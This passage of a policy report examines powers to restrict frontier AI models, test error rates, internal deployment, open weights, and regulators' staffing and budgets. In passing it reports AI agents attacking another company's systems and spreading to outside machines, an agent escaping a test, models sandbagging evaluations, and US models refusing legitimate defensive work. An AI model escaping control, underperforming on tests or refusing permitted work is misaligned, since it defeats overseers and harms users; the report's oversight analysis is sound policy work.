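The emergency powers in the July bill are the most detailed of the American proposals. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan summarises how they would work:

1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order restricting or suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order lasts at most 45 days.
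2. A final order requires a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts at most 90 days, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
3. Every order must give its reasons, the exact restrictions and the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions or the danger passes.
4. The developer may demand a hearing, then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and finally to the appeals court there.
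5. Congress receives a copy of each order. Breaking one can cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models. But the deadlines and penalties listed here come from the July text and could change.

If these rules had applied in June, a provisional order issued on June 12 would have expired on July 27. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, so the time limit would have made no difference. The duty to state reasons and conditions would have helped, because Anthropic's customers could have read why they had lost access and what would restore it.

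The July bill would make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause might not prevent a repeat of the action taken on June 12. Commerce justified lifting the controls with an assessment of diversion risks, so a future Secretary could again use export law and cite a reason other than catastrophic risk. Congress would have to address export controls directly to prevent that.

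The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, the Secretary would have to work without its standards until July 2028, and would probably make the same kind of case-by-case judgement that the senators complained about.

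The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, argues that liability for severe harm is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. Liability doesn't require an official to decide anything in advance. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

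The European Commission's powers are permanent but slower to use. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the act or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about harm across the EU. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and can make the developer's promises binding. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a required measure, refuses access for an evaluation or otherwise breaks the rules. For a large company, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

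This procedure suits a developer that has neglected its duties for months, but it is less suitable for a model that is attacking other companies' systems now. The American emergency proposals have the opposite weakness, because a Secretary who can suspend a model only when a catastrophe is imminent has no good response to ordinary carelessness. A complete law would need powers to deal with both carelessness and emergencies.

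An order is also useless if the developer cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Anthropic switched off two products within hours in June, so a developer can cut off ordinary customer access quickly. Stopping thousands of agents that got onto outside machines on their own would be harder, and a regulator could ask developers to rehearse it.

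Officials should be able to choose among several kinds of order, because models fail in different ways. If testers find a jailbreak, the developer can repair the safeguard and may only need to limit access in the meantime. If the problem is the model's underlying ability, the developer can restrict the model to customers it has checked. If an agent has escaped from a test, the urgent step is to cut its connections and keep the records, and a ban on sales would not help.

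Officials can use any of these powers for political ends. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the June order may have been legitimate. It fears that an official could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of approval. It wants public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn a restriction. Carvao also wants clear standards and review deadlines. Publishing reasons is the easiest of these protections to provide and probably the most effective, because it lets rivals and customers compare how officials treat different companies.

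### Weighing delay against missed danger

Some decisions will be wrong however carefully a law divides the burden of proof. For example, if 50 of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test that caught 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would miss 10 dangerous models and flag 95 safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
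| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, are dangerous, so a regulator who stops every flagged model will be wrong more often than right, even with a fairly good test. A cleared model has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for an untested one, but ten dangerous models still get through.

Stopping every flagged model can be worthwhile even if most of the flagged models are harmless. Let H be the harm a dangerous model would do, and D the cost of holding back a harmless one. If stopping a dangerous model prevents all of the harm, the policy is worthwhile when 40 × H is greater than 95 × D, or when H is more than about 2.4 times D. If H is $1 billion, the figure in the American bills, the policy is worthwhile unless each mistaken delay costs more than about $420 million.

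Making the test stricter delays more harmless models for each extra dangerous one it catches. Suppose a lower threshold raises the share of dangerous models caught to 96%, but also raises the share of harmless models flagged to 30%. The regulator catches eight more dangerous models and delays 190 more harmless ones. That is almost 24 mistaken delays for each extra catch, so the change is worthwhile only if a delay costs less than about $42 million. Holding back a leading company's main product for three months could easily cost more, including the loss to its customers. To justify the stricter test, a regulator would then need to believe that the harm could go well beyond $1 billion, which is reasonable for a model that might help somebody start a pandemic.

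Officials can reduce the harm from false alarms by retesting flagged models. In the first version of the example, they could briefly hold all 135 flagged models and give them a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, the second would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about ten of the 95 harmless ones. Officials would then place long restrictions on about 42 models, three-quarters of them dangerous, and release some 85 harmless models after a short wait. But the second test would miss eight more dangerous models, bringing the total missed to 18. It therefore needs to be more thorough than the first, and different enough not to miss the same models. A model that deliberately underperforms on one test may do the same on the other.

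The FRONTIER Act's two stages could work this way, with an investigation of up to 45 days followed by an order lasting up to 90 days. But the procedure would apply only when catastrophe is imminent, so most flagged models would not qualify.

A real regulator would see far fewer than 1,000 models. If it tested 25 a year with the same rates, it would catch about one dangerous model a year, miss one every four years and wrongly delay two or three a year. It would have too few cases to learn from experience whether its test catches 80% of dangerous models. Testers can roughly estimate that rate by deliberately training models to misbehave, as Anthropic did with a version of Claude Opus 4.8, and counting how many the test catches. This estimate is likely to be too high, because models made dangerous on purpose may be easier to catch than those that become dangerous by accident.

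### Models that developers never release

All of this assumes that a regulator gets to decide on the model. If a law requires approval only before release, a developer can use a model internally for months, or permanently, without seeking it.

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest example, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to sell. Neither an approval requirement for releases nor the Chinese rules, which cover services offered to the public, would have applied to that model. A strict release rule without rules for internal use might even make matters worse, because it would give developers another reason to keep their strongest models inside the company.

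Two of the American proposals go further and cover internal use. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. ARI's coalition also asked the Senate for examination at both stages. An emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act could restrict internal use or development itself.

Internal deployment is difficult to oversee in practice because it has no launch date. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and staff may try a new one on the day it becomes available. Requiring a full evaluation of each version would overwhelm any testing body. A regulator could instead choose a few moments when the danger rises sharply, such as the first time a model works as an agent with access to the internet, to the company's live systems or to the code that trains its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve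 future ones suggests that developers can tolerate a short pause at such a moment. An evaluator could run a first round of tests in those two weeks.

Orders that restrict internal use also need exceptions. If officials halted all work with a dangerous model, the developer could not investigate why it had misbehaved or test a fix. The order could let a small, named team continue that work on isolated machines, with complete logs.

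### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the files, run them privately and share them. A court can order the developer to delete its copy and websites to stop offering downloads, but people in other countries will still have theirs. Users can leave out the developer's screening software and train away the model's refusals. They can also add better tools years later, which may make the model more capable than it was when tested. The same problems arise if someone steals the weights.

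If a regulator mistakenly clears a dangerous model that the developer runs itself, officials can withdraw it after the first sign of trouble and prevent much of the harm. If the developer has published the weights, the harm can continue for as long as anyone has a copy. The harm from a mistaken clearance, H, is therefore larger for open weights, and a regulator should accept more false alarms when deciding whether to allow their release than when assessing a model that stays on the developer's computers.

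A waiting period before publishing the weights would help. The developer could first offer the model through its own service for several months, while testers and ordinary users look for problems, and publish the weights only if they find nothing serious. Testers should use that time to train the model further, as an attacker would.

Blocking an open model can also hurt the researchers, small companies and people defending against attacks who rely on such models. According to the senators' letter, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. A national order also has no effect on weights that a developer publishes abroad. If a Chinese company is going to release an equally capable model three months later, blocking an American one gives defenders about three months to repair the flaws that such models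 can find.

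## Staff, money and time

A government that suspends a model has to retest it before lifting the suspension, and it must use the same scarce specialists who test new models. Britain has more than 100 technical staff in one institute. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has a much smaller unit.

### What the main agencies have

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff by March 2026, according to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), which ran it at the time. DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million (about $80 million) for each of the next four years. In October, the government increased this as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute will get an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding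 to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over four years, that would raise its annual budget from £60 million to £90 million.

Reorganisation could still slow the institute down. In July, members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to it while a new department for business, innovation, science and trade was being set up. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, said such a change takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported.

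CAISI, the American unit now called CAISSI, has less than a fifth of UK AISI's budget. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for AI work at NIST, its parent agency, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In that letter, members of Congress asked for more. IFP, a think tank, puts the unit's operating budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little for its tasks. NIST's whole AI programme, which includes CAISI, has 93 posts.

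NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for $16 million more for CAISI, for a total of $27 million, and for 34 new posts. NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. But more money will not produce public reports while officials keep CAISI from publishing. Congress was still considering the request in June, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

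The agencies around CAISI are shrinking, which hurts CAISI because it is small and borrows specialists from them. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. NIST has lost more than 700 positions since January 2025, and its information technology laboratory is down to 289 staff after losing about 89 in a year, CyberScoop reported. CISA, which helps run the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in April than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk.

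The European Commission counted more than 125 staff at the EU AI Office in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The Commission also invited bids that year for about €9 million of outside technical help. Some of the office's staff can run tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records that office staff ran hacking evaluations in an international exercise in July 2025.

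Computing can cost less than the people who design a test. At the median price of $168 per success, UK AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000, whereas building the network took five months. But at the same price, running a full set of 95 tasks ten times each would cost about $160,000 per model, or $3.2 million for 20 models, almost a third of CAISI's $10 million. The true cost would be lower because many tasks are shorter than Zero Energy, although UK AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

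Agencies also need their own hardware, or secure access to someone else's, for tests that retrain a model or inspect its internals. UK AISI can use Britain's public supercomputers. NIST's funding request for CAISI includes about $1.8 million for equipment.

### Pay and hiring

The specialists among NIST's 34 new staff would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year, depending on grade. That is close to the average American salaries for deep learning engineers, which Stein and colleagues found were $150,000 to $182,000 in 2024. The leading developers pay much more. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research engineering jobs at over $300,000, not counting shares. A government can hire a competent engineer at its usual rates, but will struggle to attract the few people who have trained frontier models or broken their safeguards.

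In June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, proposed a partial remedy. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let the unit pay critical technical experts more than the standard federal scale, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The $100 million is nearly four times what NIST asked for. Both measures remain proposals, and an authorisation would only permit the spending. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

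The US Tech Force, which the administration launched in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies, had taken on only 10 people by early June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Executive Order 14409 then gave the federal personnel office until August 1 to increase cybersecurity hiring through the programme. Many agencies would share any recruits. In March, CAISI itself also invited AI experts to express interest in working there, Smith (2026) reported.

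### Different staff for different roles

An agency that collects reports can manage with very few engineers, but one that tests models cannot.

| Role | Permanent staff | Specialists to call on |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | Lawyers, investigators, an engineer who can read system cards | Statisticians; people with security clearance for sensitive incidents |
| Testing models | Machine learning engineers, cyber and biology specialists, statisticians, people with security clearance | Lawyers to negotiate access |
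| Supervising private evaluators | Auditors, lawyers, a few experienced testers | Cyber and biology specialists to repeat important tests |
| Restricting a model | Lawyers, senior decision-makers, engineers who can explain a result in court | Specialists who can estimate the harm; people with clearance for classified evidence |

In other industries too, regulators that oversee private auditors can employ more generalists than regulators that examine products themselves. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists made up more than 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams, because the agency itself examines complex products such as medical devices.

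NIST's list of new posts suits a testing body. It includes 14 AI scientists and research engineers and two specialists in offensive hacking, but no post with the title of auditor, lawyer, statistician or biologist. CAISI could borrow some of these specialists from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. If Congress also asked it to license private evaluators, as the June draft proposed, CAISI would need to hire more staff, including people with different skills.

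Security clearances require planning because background checks can take months. If an agency starts the check only when a classified problem arises, it may receive a model, test it and see it released before the specialist is cleared to work on the problem.

### How many testers

Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year and an agency tests each for three kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Testing one model for one kind of risk takes 12 person-weeks, for instance four people for three weeks. The year's work is then 20 × 3 × 12 = 720 person-weeks. If a tester works 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training, the agency needs about 16 full-time testers.

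If it also tested the newest internal model at each of five developers every month, it would run 60 more checks a year. These checks are shorter, at eight person-weeks per risk area. Across three risk areas, they would add 60 × 3 × 8 = 1,440 person-weeks, bringing the total to 2,160 and the staff to about 49. At NIST's lower specialist salary, with benefits, 49 testers would cost about $9.7 million a year. That is nearly all of CAISI's current budget, and it excludes managers, computing and staff to write new tests.

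Twelve person-weeks may be too few. Stein and colleagues estimated that expert testing for a single type of danger could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks proved serious. Even the low end, ten people for a month, is about 43 person-weeks. At that rate, the 20 releases alone would need about 59 testers. The estimates were rough and date from early 2024, and better tools have since made some of the work faster. The estimates help explain why Stein and colleagues thought a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff.

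An agency staffed for the annual average would also be short of testers in busy periods. In the American executive order's 30-day window, or about 21 working days, 16 testers can do about 67 person-weeks of work. If three releases fall in the same window, the agency needs 108 person-weeks. It could test one model fully and most of a second, but not the third. Or it could spend about seven and a half person-weeks on each risk area, rather than 12, and risk missing something in all three models. Testing all three properly would take 26 people.

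Such clusters would be common. If the 20 releases came at random times, nearly a quarter of all 30-day periods would contain three or more. Real clusters are probably more frequent, because developers tend to respond to each other's launches with their own. An agency that hires enough staff for an average month will therefore be short-staffed several times a year.

The larger agency would cope better. Its 49 testers could do about 206 person-weeks of work in the window. The monthly internal checks would take 120, leaving 86 for the three releases. Postponing the check at one developer would free another 24, just enough to cover the releases. The testers would also have seen earlier versions of some of the models, so they would not start from nothing.

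Both calculations assume that any tester can do any job. But a biologist cannot take over a hacking test. Three models with new cyber abilities would overwhelm the cyber team while other teams had time to spare. An agency could reduce this problem by training its engineers to work in two risk areas.

### Borrowed people, money and machines

Secondments, in which another organisation lends an employee for a fixed period, bring in expertise quickly. But the lender can recall the employee, and a secondee from a developer has divided loyalties. Staff can also leave for other parts of government. Reuters reported a White House plan to move three senior CAISI officials, which is a serious matter for a unit this small.

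The June draft includes a useful safeguard. Before a contractor, consultant or fellow from outside the federal government does AI work for an agency, that person and the agency's head would have to certify that the work includes no inherently governmental functions, meaning decisions that only officials may make. A fellow could run a test and explain the result, but a government employee would have to decide whether to restrict the model. The agency should also keep secondees from working on their employers' models.

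Contractors can help with sudden peaks in work. Stein and colleagues suggest that an agency keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with terms agreed in advance so that they can start quickly. National laboratories are another source of skilled people, many with security clearance. Under the June draft, CAISI would normally have to reimburse the laboratories, so it would need to budget for this. At least one agency employee in each risk area should be able to rerun a contractor's test, so that the agency can judge the work.

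Fees make the companies that create the work pay for it. The June draft would let CAISI charge large developers and the private evaluators it licenses, and Stein and colleagues recommend combining fees with public money. But an agency with five large payers would lose a fifth of its fee income if one dropped out. A compulsory annual charge, set by law and unrelated to test results, would give companies less influence than a fee negotiated for each test.

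Gifts create more dependence than fees because the giver can withdraw them. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The government is contributing £100 million, so the two companies could supply two-thirds of the total. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, which makes the conflict of interest less direct, but officials who rely on it may still hesitate to restrict a model from either company. A binding multi-year commitment would reduce the companies' leverage.

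Automation saves the most labour, since AI agents can run tests and grade answers around the clock. It also introduces errors that are easy to miss. Adan and colleagues report that in the July 2025 international exercise, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on which model did the grading. Newer models are probably more accurate, but an agency loses some independence if it uses a developer's model to grade that developer's products. The agency can use graders from two companies and have people check a random sample of the answers and every case in which the graders disagree.

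### Sharing tests between countries

Governments can divide the work by sharing tests. UK AISI has published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other countries do not have to write their own. An international network of AI institutes also ran three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues examined the published record of what each of the network's ten members did.

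An institute with design authority decides what to test and how to score it, while one with infrastructure authority controls the computing power, funding and model access that the test needs. A country can have some design authority without infrastructure authority, but it then depends on others to run the tests it designs.

Kenya's experience is the clearest example. In February 2025, Kenyan staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, while Singapore ran the tests on its own platform. In July, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the published reports, which list Kenyan staff as co-authors, the lead institute ran the tasks and the scoring followed its rules. Automated grades differed from human grades most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff, who were best able to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, therefore had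 little control over the grading.

Wealth does not fully explain this division. Canada is rich, but the reports do not mention it running a model either, whereas Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may leave out some work and that Canada, and perhaps Kenya, may have chosen its role. Specialisation can be efficient, since ten countries do not each need their own copy of the same platform. But a country that has never run a shared test cannot repeat it when a new model appears or check a result it doubts.

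They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. These terms should last several years, and each participant should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools it helped build. A smaller institute has the most bargaining power before it contributes its data and language experts, so it should ask for these terms then.

The exercises were also easier to share than a test of an unreleased model would be. The two models Singapore tested in the February exercise had public weights. A country that has no agreement with the developer of an unreleased model depends on what its partners are willing and allowed to tell it.

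### Working without a laboratory

A small country can still produce evidence that larger institutes lack by testing released models in its own languages and on local dangers, such as a scam that imitates a national payment service. Some useful work needs little or no computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation in Adan and colleagues' study, needed only about 20 hours on powerful graphics chips for its research on speech recognition. Kenyan researchers at Qhala read the documentation for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, and found, without running any models, that the test neglected tropical diseases and relied on Western clinical assumptions. A regulator with two or three technical staff could examine a developer's safety tests in the same way.

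None of the 12 African projects in the study documented access to a model before its release, so their evidence came too late for the release decision. A small country that wants earlier information could ask UK AISI for confidential summaries, or ask developers for the same reports they send to larger governments. It should not tell its citizens that it has checked a model if it has only read someone else's conclusions.

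A US state has more legal power over developers than most small countries do. It can require documents, investigate false statements and demand the records behind a doubtful test. It needs lawyers and a few engineers to do this, and it can share the engineers with other states. Five specialists at NIST's lower salary would cost about $1 million a year with benefits, or $100,000 per state if ten states split the cost. The specialists could read system cards, question developers and repeat simple safeguard tests on public products. The states would need to agree in advance who directs the team when two states want it at once.

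Sector regulators, such as those for banks, medicines or electricity, can start with the companies that use AI. These regulators already know what a safe loan decision or a correct drug dose looks like, so they can test the finished system on realistic cases without access to the model's internals. They also don't need a laboratory to require that a bank, for example, can keep operating if its supplier shuts off a model. Anthropic shut off two models within hours in June.
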